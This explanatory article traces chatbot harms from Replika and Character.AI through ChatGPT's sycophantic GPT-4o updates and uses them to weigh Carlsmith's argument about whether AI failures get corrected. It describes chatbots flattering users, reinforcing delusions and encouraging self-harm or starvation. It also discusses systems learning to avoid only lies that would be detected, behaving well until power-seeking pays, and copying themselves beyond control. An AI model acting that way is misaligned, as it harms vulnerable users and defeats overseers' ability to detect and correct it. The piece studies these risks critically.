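# Chatbot harms that continued after they became public, and what they show about whether AI failures get corrected

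## The claim that AI failures get corrected, and what would count against it

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. General chatbots, the best known of which is OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer questions and help with almost any kind of writing or work. Companion apps such as Character.AI offer a continuing relationship with a simulated character. Both run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the preceding text. Developers then train the models further to be helpful and safe.

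Press reports and lawsuits have linked some conversations with these products to serious harm. One such harm is emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for attachment or comfort in a way that displaces other relationships or is hard to stop. Some cases involve self-harm or suicide by people who had confided in a chatbot. Others involve delusion reinforcement, in which the chatbot treats a user's false and fixed belief as true or adds to it. The press term "AI psychosis" covers this and more, and is not a diagnosis. Much of the detail comes from court complaints, which are one side's allegations. The parties often disagree about whether the chatbot contributed to the harm or was only present while a person already in crisis got worse.

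Some people expect that when a released AI system misbehaves, someone will notice and fix it before the problem grows. Critics of this view cite the chatbot harms, which continued for months while newspapers reported them and families sued.

### Carlsmith's argument

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) considers the expectation that AI failures get corrected as part of a larger argument. Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how likely power-seeking misalignment was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Power-seeking misalignment means an AI system gaining or keeping influence in ways its makers did not intend, in pursuit of its own objectives. An existential catastrophe is a drastic loss of what humanity's future could be worth. His argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

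1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Building such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to release (40 percent).
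4. Some released systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40 percent).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5 percent, but he considered that figure uncertain. When he used low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

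Other critics dispute more basic parts of the argument. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad disputes the mathematical results that are supposed to establish that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power. Whether AI failures get corrected is a separate question that bears mainly on premise 5. It also bears on premise 4 to a lesser degree, because Carlsmith doubts that premise partly on the grounds that people would have seen earlier failures and responded to them.

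A good deal hangs on it. The first four premises together come to about 13.5 percent, so on Carlsmith's numbers there is roughly a one-in-seven chance of trillion-dollar damage from AI systems seeking power. Premise 5 then decides how much of that becomes irreversible. If humanity's powers of correction were good enough to bring it down from 40 to 10 percent, the total would fall to about 1.3 percent. If they were bad enough to push it up to 80, the total would be about 10. (These variations are simple arithmetic on his figures, and he does not propose them himself.)

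Carlsmith settles on 40 percent partly because he sees a very large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and humanity losing control of its future. A system that seeks power may need computing capacity, money, the ability to hide, human helpers or control of automated factories. At each point it would meet opposition from other AI systems and from people, who by then would have better tools for detecting and containing AI. But many misaligned systems competing with each other could leave humans just as powerless as a single system could. Carlsmith also thinks a world that has already failed to prevent a trillion dollars of such damage is in a dire position and is far from certain to recover.

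### Warning shots, and why they may not be enough

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI system seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from succeeding. Correction can be easy, as when a laboratory sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. A broader definition is needed for chatbots, one that covers any change after release that reduces a harmful behaviour or people's exposure to it, including changes that a company is legally forced to make.

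Carlsmith expects early failures. Weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at anticipating when someone will stop them, so unintended power-seeking should appear first where people can still contain it. These early failures are warning shots, limited and visible failures that could prompt people to prevent a larger one. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, drew the hopeful conclusion that if progress is gradual, people should see signs of a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and would presumably not keep building systems that failed in the same way.

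Carlsmith finds this too optimistic. Recognising a problem does not solve it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which behaviour gets noticed, so visible failures could become rarer while the fault remained, and developers could mistake this for success. Finally, developers may know that their systems are unsafe and release them anyway, because they rate the risk lower than others do or want the profit. Their more cautious rivals then feel pressure to follow. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments discussed it at high levels in the late 1960s, and consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem of emissions remains unsolved. He grants that harms from AI may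 be more immediate and easier to trace to their source.

He also acknowledges that one correction can lead to larger ones, such as product recalls, new laws, changed safety standards or international agreements, and that people have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to a sharp reduction in nuclear power in countries like the United States, and human cloning has not spread. He says these feedback loops fail if AI capabilities rise faster than institutions can learn, if safe methods burden careful developers so much that they fall behind, or if misaligned systems behave well for years after release because openly seeking power is not yet worth the risk.

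Carlsmith has since moved to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he is substantially more worried about misalignment than the median view there. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he grants that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. He is more hopeful about regulation within a country than about restraint between countries, though still fairly pessimistic about both. Chatbot harms are mostly a domestic problem, which is the easier kind, because a company can change its own product and a national court or legislature can make it do so without a treaty.

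The chatbot harms are also not warning shots of the most worrying kind, which Carlsmith says require a system with some understanding of its own situation. He gives GPT-3 (a 2020 language model) producing false information as an example that does not qualify. A companion app can likewise flatter a lonely user without pursuing any goal. The chatbot record is evidence about the human side of correction, namely how quickly companies, courts and governments respond to a failure they can see.

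### The inference, step by step

The hopeful inference has four steps, and a case offered as a counterexample has something different to prove at each.

1. Released systems misbehave. For chatbots, someone has to show that the product's behaviour contributed to harm. That distressed people used it is not enough.
2. The public learns of it. There must be a date after which the developer and the authorities could not plausibly claim ignorance. Harm that stays hidden in private conversations also breaks the inference, but it breaks it for lack of information, and says little about how people act on a warning they have received.
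3. Developers, courts or governments act. A failure at this point means that a workable remedy existed and the people able to apply it did not, or did so only after a long delay. If no remedy existed, the obstacle was technical.
4. The behaviour falls before it grows. An announcement does not settle this. Somebody has to measure the behaviour before and after the change, in the product that people actually use, and find out how far the harm spread in the meantime.

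One clear counterexample refutes the claim that visible AI failures always get fixed in time. A more sensible claim is that they usually get fixed in time, or that the response gets stronger as the stakes rise. A single slow correction should lower confidence in that claim only somewhat.

"It was not corrected" can also mean several things. Two measurements help to keep them apart. The correction lag is the time from public knowledge of a harm to a change that measurably reduces it. The remaining rate is how often the harmful behaviour still occurs after a correction. With these there are four outcomes to distinguish:

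- No correction. The behaviour continues at its old rate. A new safety feature that leaves the rate and people's exposure where they were belongs here, however prominently the company announces it.
- Late correction. The rate falls a long way, but only after the harm has spread. How late is too late depends on growth: six months matters much more for a product whose audience is doubling than for one with steady use.
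- Partial correction. The rate falls and stays well above zero, or it falls only for some people or some settings, for example for teenagers but not adults, or in short conversations but not long ones.
- Correction followed by relapse. The rate falls and later climbs again, perhaps because the company brings back an old model or adds a feature that revives the behaviour.

Late correction is most worrying if AI capabilities are rising fast, because the systems then become much more capable during the same delay. Partial correction and relapse are closer to Carlsmith's band-aids, which reduce the visible symptom without removing its cause.

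A failure that persists at a low rate can still affect many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. A behaviour affecting one user in 100,000 would then reach 5,000 people a week. If the rate halved while the number of users doubled, the number of people affected would stay the same.

### How developers change a chatbot after release

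The quickest change is to the system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before the conversation. New wording can take effect within hours, but it doesn't change the underlying model. A rollback, which replaces a released version with an earlier one, is nearly as quick. OpenAI used both in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rewrote the system prompt late on a Sunday night and on Monday began a rollback that took around 24 hours. A rollback requires an earlier version that behaved better, and it discards whatever else the update improved.

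Retraining changes the model itself. As OpenAI describes it, the developer first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then has it write its own and adjusts it towards those that score well on a mix of correctness, safety and whether users like them. This takes longer, but it is routine. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, each with new training, so it had a chance to retrain the model every two or three months.

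Two other measures leave the model itself unchanged. Filters are separate programs that check messages and block or replace some of them, or show the user a crisis line. They miss some dangerous messages and stop some harmless ones. Age limits keep minors out of a product or restrict what it offers them. They reduce minors' exposure but don't change how the chatbot behaves towards everyone else, and they work only as well as the company can tell users' ages.

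A change to the chat product may not reach the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model. Researchers often run their tests through the API, so their results can differ from what the public sees in the app.

Some of these tools work within a day or two, so engineering alone cannot explain a delay of many months unless the fault comes from how developers train the model, as sycophancy partly does.

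### How training on human feedback can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. It is a nuisance when someone asks for comments on a poem, but it can reinforce the delusion of someone who believes that strangers are following him.

Training on human feedback usually works in two stages. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict which one people prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this does to agreement (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the idealised case, the probability of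 answer $y$ to prompt $x$ after training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before this training, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes. Every answer gets a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, that grows with its score. For a given prompt, sycophancy increases exactly when answers that endorse the user's false belief have a higher average weight than answers that do not.

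As an invented example, suppose a model endorses a false belief in 20 percent of its answers before this training, and those answers carry three times the weight of the others. After the training, it endorses the belief in 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43 percent, of its answers. The training amplifies a bias toward such answers that is already in the scores, so it has little effect if the model almost never endorsed the belief before. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that such biases were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

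It is less clear than it used to seem why chatbots tilt toward agreeing with users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, which makes chatbots itself, re-examined this using a grader that separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. In three datasets of human comparisons, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result. Much of the preference was for agreeing with people who were right.

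However, the results behind these averages vary a lot depending on who does the rating. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from real users of an open website. It was slightly negative in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators across five countries to study diverse values. OpenAI's diagnosis of its April 2025 update fits this pattern reasonably well. The company had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Clicks from people rating their own conversations are closer to Chatbot Arena votes than to a recruited panel's ratings.

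Better raters would not remove every cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This happened without retraining, so a company that has reduced sycophancy in training could bring some of it back by giving its chatbot a memory of its users.

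Partial remedies have existed since at least August 2023, when *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* reported that a light extra round of training, on examples in which a statement's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion, reduced sycophancy in several settings. Sufficiently large models stopped agreeing with users who got simple additions wrong. A weeks-long conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality is a very different case, because there is no answer key. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) about the GPT-4o episode expected small gains from targeted fixes and thought a full solution would need more substantial changes to how developers build and train models. Shapira and colleagues propose one such change, a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. It would not necessarily reduce the sycophancy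 a model already had before that training.

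## Companion apps from the first warnings to Character.AI's bankruptcy

The first public warnings about chatbots and vulnerable people concerned companion apps. They came in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and Character.AI had been public for about six months.

### Replika and Chai

Luka, a company in San Francisco, launched Replika in 2017. The app gives each user a simulated friend or partner, and many users came to depend on theirs. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, because the app did not check ages and, in the authority's view, put children and emotionally fragile people at risk. The same month Luka removed erotic role-play for everyone. Users described the change as a bereavement, and volunteer moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March Luka restored the feature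 for people who had joined before February. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million and found that the app's age checks were still deficient.

On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, a father of two. He had spent six weeks discussing his fears about the climate with a chatbot called Eliza on the app Chai. The account comes from his widow, who believed he would still be alive without those conversations, and from chat logs she gave the newspaper. Chai's makers said they had rushed to add a crisis message once they heard of the death, and it was in place within days. When journalists at Vice then tested the app, it still gave dangerous answers about suicide.

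### Character.AI and the death of Sewell Setzer

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Google's conversational model LaMDA, founded Character Technologies in 2021. They released Character.AI on the web on 16 September 2022 and as a phone app on 23 May 2023, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in the state's lawsuit against the company. Anyone can make a character by supplying a name, a description and some sample dialogue. The language model then predicts what that character would say, and other users can talk to the character too. By August 2025 the app reportedly had more than 100 million characters. At that scale, deleting bad characters one at a time could achieve little unless the company also changed the model or restricted who could use it.

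Kentucky alleges that the founders knew the risks from the start, because Google had declined to release LaMDA over safety concerns. It quotes a 2023 interview in which Shazeer said that large companies worry about launching products that can say anything, and that a startup can move faster. The quotation shows that he understood why a large company would hesitate, but it is weaker evidence that he foresaw harm to children.

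Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google on 22 October 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* recounts her allegation that he had felt he was in love with a chatbot named after a character in "Game of Thrones". She also alleged that Character Technologies neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that, according to court documents, he exchanged messages with the chatbot in the moments before his death. Character Technologies said it was heartbroken and took safety seriously. Google said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models.

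The public knew nothing of the case until the lawsuit in October 2024, nearly eight months after the death, so the correction lag starts then. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders that August.

### The first changes, and what testers found

Character.AI announced its first changes on the day Garcia sued. Three were notices to users: a pointer to a suicide hotline triggered by certain phrases, a reworded disclaimer that characters are not real people, and a message after an hour of use. The company also said it was changing its models for minors, and by December a spokesperson was describing a separate model for teenagers that made sensitive or suggestive content less likely, according to KIOS's *Lawsuit* (2024).

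KCRW's *Dangerous AI?*, an interview that month with the Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku, adds that the company had raised the age for users from 12 to 17. This was probably the app-store rating, since Character.AI still admitted teenagers and had just built a model for them. Parents can learn something from an age rating, but it does little to stop a child who already has the app.

In November 2024, reporters at the technology site Futurism tested the app. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that they found many characters devoted to suicide. Some had profiles claiming skill in suicide prevention but drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. One character took offence when the reporters said they wanted help from a human being, and discouraged them from contacting a hotline, only weeks after the company had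 added its hotline message. Because the reporters were looking for bad characters, their tests show what a user could find on the app but not how often an ordinary user would come across it.

In December two Texas families sued. They alleged that the app had exposed a girl to sexualised content from the age of nine. They also claimed that a 17-year-old boy had harmed himself after a chatbot encouraged it, and that another chatbot had told him it sympathised with children who kill their parents. Character.AI would not discuss the lawsuit but pointed to its guardrails and its model for teenagers. The conversations in the complaint took place before that model existed, so they cannot show whether it worked.

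An April 2025 assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, is better evidence on that question because the teenage model had been running for about four months by then. Common Sense rated the app an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Kentucky, which relies on the same assessment, says the guardrails were especially weak in voice mode, where teenagers could easily reach explicit role-play. The company's changes to the model were apparently insufficient or didn't cover every part of the product.

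In March 2025, Character.AI also began offering parents a weekly email that showed how long their child had used the app and with which characters, but not the content of the chats. A parent who received the email might well step in, but parents received it only if the child had given their true age and agreed to add them.

### The ruling of May 2025 and a looser filter

Character.AI asked the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what its chatbots write. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed because she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* mentions the ruling briefly in an article about the company's change of direction. Conway did not decide whether the app had contributed to Setzer's death or order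 any changes to it, but her ruling made a trial, and the disclosure of internal documents before it, much more likely.

In June 2025, however, the new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, promised users several improvements within 60 days, including a "less overbearing" filter. People Matters' *Character.AI names Karandeep Anand as CEO* reprints his letter, in which he said the company cared deeply about safety but the app too often blocked harmless messages. He may have been right, and a company can fix that problem without letting more harmful messages through. But Character.AI had a wrongful-death case pending and published no figures on how many harmful messages the filter missed before or after the change.

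Character.AI was also replacing its own models, which had become too expensive to build. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that by August 2025 the company relied on open-source models from DeepSeek, Meta and others. This makes it hard to tell what any safety change did. If harmful answers became rarer or more common during 2025, the cause could have been the model for teenagers, the filter or a different base model.

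### The end of open-ended chat for minors

In August 2025 the Texas attorney general opened an investigation, and in September the families of three more minors sued in Colorado and New York. One of the minors, Juliana Peralta, had died at 13 in November 2023, before Setzer, but the public only learned of her case almost two years later. According to BOOM's *Character.AI Faces Lawsuits Linking Chatbots to Teen Harm*, her family alleged that the app did nothing to stop her or alert anyone when she spoke of suicide. The company said it was deeply saddened by her death and invested heavily in safety.

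On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat (free back-and-forth conversation with a character) from 24 November. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. The claim had some merit, because no earlier change had removed the activity itself, and this one did not depend on the model producing safe replies or on a distressed teenager reading a notice. A 15-year-old who had given a true birthdate could no longer have the kind of conversation described in the lawsuits.

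It is harder to judge how much the limit reduced minors' exposure, because nobody has published a count of how many still chat freely. Kentucky alleges that minors could easily get around the limit with a false birthdate, despite the company's claim to have added age assurance. It also objects to Stories, a replacement feature in which minors set up scenes between characters, because some scenes involved explicit relationships and violence. According to Bot Mutiny's account of a later court filing by a group of states, company records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts by 13 March 2025, of which over 2.1 million, about a tenth, had a declared age under 18. The states think the app had misclassified many other minors as adults.

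The New York case also shows why a company might hesitate to cut users off. The family alleged that their daughter attempted suicide after she lost access to the app. Replika's users had reacted badly to a sudden change too. Character.AI announced the cut-off almost four weeks ahead and at first limited minors to two hours a day. The risk of harm from a sudden cut-off is a reasonable argument for withdrawing access gradually, but it explains only weeks of delay, and the lawsuit was already a year old.

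Character.AI responded much faster to a copyright complaint. Disney sent the company a letter in September 2025 demanding that it remove Disney's characters, and by 1 October the company said it had done so. Removing characters on a known list is easier than working out who is a child, so the cases aren't equivalent. Still, the company could change its catalogue within weeks when a powerful rights-holder asked, and it could have done the same with characters devoted to suicide.

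### The settlements and Kentucky's evidence

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy reports that the terms were not available and that Character.AI declined to comment. The families may have won changes to the product as well as money, but no such change is public. The settlements also ended the cases in which a court was most likely to decide whether the chatbots had contributed to a child's death.

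Kentucky sued the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the suit the first chatbot-harm case brought by any state. The public version had many passages blacked out until 7 October 2026, when Attorney General Russell Coleman filed the full text. The newly visible passages include conversations that Kentucky dates to 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit and the first safety changes. In one, a user was unhappy with their appearance, and a chatbot insulted them and recommended starvation. In another, a chatbot encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. Kentucky alleges that some of the users were children.

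NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* reports that it is unclear how these chats came about, and that Character.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, though it has said that it prioritises users' safety. Some of the chats could come from investigators trying to provoke a bad answer. That explanation fits less well with a March 2025 email to the company's help centre, in which a user wrote that a chatbot had mocked their mental health and told them to kill themselves. If the email is genuine, the company had a direct report of the behaviour five months after Garcia's lawsuit, though the email does not show how common such messages were.

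Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and could not. This is mildly encouraging, but it was one journalist's informal test, and a handful of conversations will usually miss a rare fault. If one conversation in a hundred with a distressed user went badly wrong, someone who tried ten would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure.

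Kentucky's transcripts don't cover the period after minors lost open-ended chat. There is one later case involving adults. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action alleging that a character had presented itself as a licensed doctor. Character.AI labels its characters as chatbots, but the label helps only if the user believes it rather than the character.

### Bankruptcy and sale

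Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep running under US court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company listed assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million each. It said it would wind the platform down if no buyer wanted to keep it going (Abraham, 2026, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*).

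The evidence is mixed on whether legal pressure drove Character.AI into bankruptcy. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But it had been looking for a buyer or new investors since the summer of 2025, when its subscriptions brought in about $30 million a year and running large models was expensive. By the time it filed, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Legal costs were probably part of those losses, but no public breakdown shows how large a part. The app stayed open after the filing, and what users could do on it did not change.

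Two days later, 40 state attorneys general told the court what conditions they would want any buyer to meet. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026) quotes their concern about the number of minors on the app and the speed of bankruptcy cases. The conditions included age checks that go beyond asking for a birthdate, limits on minors' open-ended chat, better crisis safeguards, and the removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers. Bot Mutiny reports that several states had been negotiating similar terms with the company but had not reached agreement when it filed. The attorneys general also pointed out that the limit on minors was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026) says the state aims to keep the company accountable and prevent the sale of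 users' private information to the highest bidder.

Users' data soon became the main dispute. The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million for a package that included the content of users' chats, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). The firm had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms. Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* reports their complaint that nothing in the agreement would prevent the buyer from reselling the data.

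Character.AI announced on 2 December 2026 that Smirks and Pangs, backed by the venture fund Octave, had won the auction. The buyer would pay $24.7 million in cash for the app and business, or $32 million including other considerations, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. Both sales still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing due on 7 December.

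The buyer intends to keep the platform running. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reports that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This is a real concession to the states, but it has the same weakness as the chat limit, because a 14-year-old who registered as an adult would presumably be transferred with everyone else. Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026) reports that Disney has agreed to hire at least 60 of Character.AI's employees, most of those who remain. Disney's licence covers some of the safety systems but is not exclusive, so the buyer can use them too, though it may have few of the people who know how they work.

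### How long each change took

The table shows how many months passed before each change, ignoring the day of the month. The first starting point is Setzer's death in February 2024, which the public did not yet know about. The others are Garcia's lawsuit in October 2024, Futurism's tests in November and the Washington Post's reporting on the Texas cases in December.

| Change | What it altered | From the death | From the lawsuit | From Futurism's tests | From the Post's reporting |
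|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline message, disclaimer and time reminder, October 2024 | Notices | 8 | 0 | Earlier | Earlier |
| Separate model for teenagers, by December 2024 | Model, for declared minors | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weekly email to parents, March 2025 | Notices | 13 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| "Less overbearing" filter, promised June 2025 | Filter, loosened | 16 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| End of open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Access, for declared minors | 21 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
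| More crisis resources, monitoring of chats and blocking of other users, 2026 | Mostly notices and monitoring | 23 or more | 15 or more | 14 or more | 13 or more |
| Sale without minors' accounts, announced December 2026, awaiting approval | Access and data | 34 | 26 | 25 | 24 |

Notices came fastest but were the change least likely to help someone already absorbed in a conversation. The model for teenagers came within two months of the lawsuit, but Common Sense Media still judged the app unacceptable for teenagers the following spring. The first change that almost certainly reduced exposure for a large group took 13 months.

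Strictly, the correction lag has not ended, because nobody has published comparable tests from before and after the age limit. Thirteen months is therefore a lower bound, although the limit quite likely reduced minors' exposure. For adults, no change in the table clearly reduced the risk, and one may have increased it. The starting date also favors the company, because anyone in the business could have known about the general danger from the Replika order and the Belgian death, 33 and 32 months before the limit took effect.

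Character.AI's user base seems not to have grown much in the meantime. The app had about 20 million monthly users in February 2025, and news reports still gave "more than 20 million" in January 2026, though they may have been repeating an old figure. The harm was still bad, but it probably continued at about the same scale rather than growing while people argued about it.

### Meta and xAI

By the summer of 2025, other companies had had nine months to learn from Garcia's case. On 14 July, Elon Musk's company xAI added companions to its Grok app, including Ani, an animated young woman who flirts with the user and becomes more intimate as conversations continue. Apple's store rated the app for ages 12 and up at the time. The companions had some of the features that parents were already suing Character.AI over, so the lawsuits had no visible effect on xAI's design.

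Meta, which offers AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, has a better record, though it did not start well. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that internal Meta guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called its examples of such conversations mistaken, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. About two weeks later it said it was training its chatbots to avoid talking with teenagers about romance, self-harm and eating disorders, and would limit which characters teenagers could use. In January 2026 it said it would suspend all access to AI characters for teenagers until it had a new version with parental controls.

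Meta went from exposure to suspension in about five months, compared with 13 for Character.AI. It could copy a rule that Character.AI had already tried, and it had much less to lose because companion characters are a small part of its business. But the public had known about the danger to teenagers for ten months before Reuters obtained Meta's guidelines, and Meta changed them only after a report about its own chatbots.

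## ChatGPT from the spring of 2025 to the end of 2026

ChatGPT has far more users than any companion app, and many use it for help with homework, writing or code. OpenAI said in a post on 2 May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus.

### Two flattering updates

The first warnings reached OpenAI privately in March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a series of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to look into it, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former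 employees.

The public did not know about the emails, so the correction lag does not start with them. OpenAI also had little way to tell how common such conversations were. Its misuse investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

GPT-4o, the default model, had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI released an update to it in late March 2025, which staff called GG, and another on 25 April, which they called HH. Users complained about HH right away. When one of them jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI began rolling back HH on 28 April, about three days after the first complaints.

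However, OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back only as far as GG. Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people were again using GG, although the fix looked complete from the outside.

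The best-known death linked to ChatGPT also happened before HH existed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to Edelson (2026), the law firm that represents his parents. If ChatGPT contributed to his death, as his parents allege, the version involved was the one OpenAI restored on 28 April or an earlier one, so withdrawing HH could not have removed that danger.

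OpenAI's post of 2 May also shows what the company knew by then. OpenAI said that the HH update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It had not tested the update for sycophancy before releasing it, and promised to add such a test. OpenAI described the remaining version as more balanced, so it did not admit a continuing problem. But after that date it could not claim to be unaware that a flattering chatbot might harm vulnerable people.

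### Reports of delusions from May 2025

Two days later Rolling Stone published accounts from people whose partners or relatives had come to believe ChatGPT was giving them spiritual revelations. In June The New York Times reported on an accountant whom ChatGPT had told he was living in a simulated reality. Other cases followed through the summer. ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

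By November 2025, The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters had searched for these cases, so the count doesn't show how common such crises were, and some of the people may have become ill anyway. Still, by early summer the press had described how ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions in enough detail for OpenAI to know what to look for.

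OpenAI was working on the problem during these months. In June Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave a presentation to staff about protecting vulnerable users. But the first large change to the default model came in August, and by then ChatGPT had grown from about 500 million weekly users in the spring to more than 700 million. If the harmful behaviour had stayed equally common per user, it would have affected about 40 percent more people in August than in the spring.

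### GPT-5, and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, before the Raine family sued, and made it the default for everyone. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and independent testers judged it safer than GPT-4o. OpenAI would have released this new generation of model anyway, so the timing may have depended as much on the development schedule as on the reports of harm.

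OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day it released GPT-5. Many users objected that GPT-5 was cold, and some said they had lost a friend, much as Replika's users had in 2023. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within the week. Free users stayed on GPT-5.

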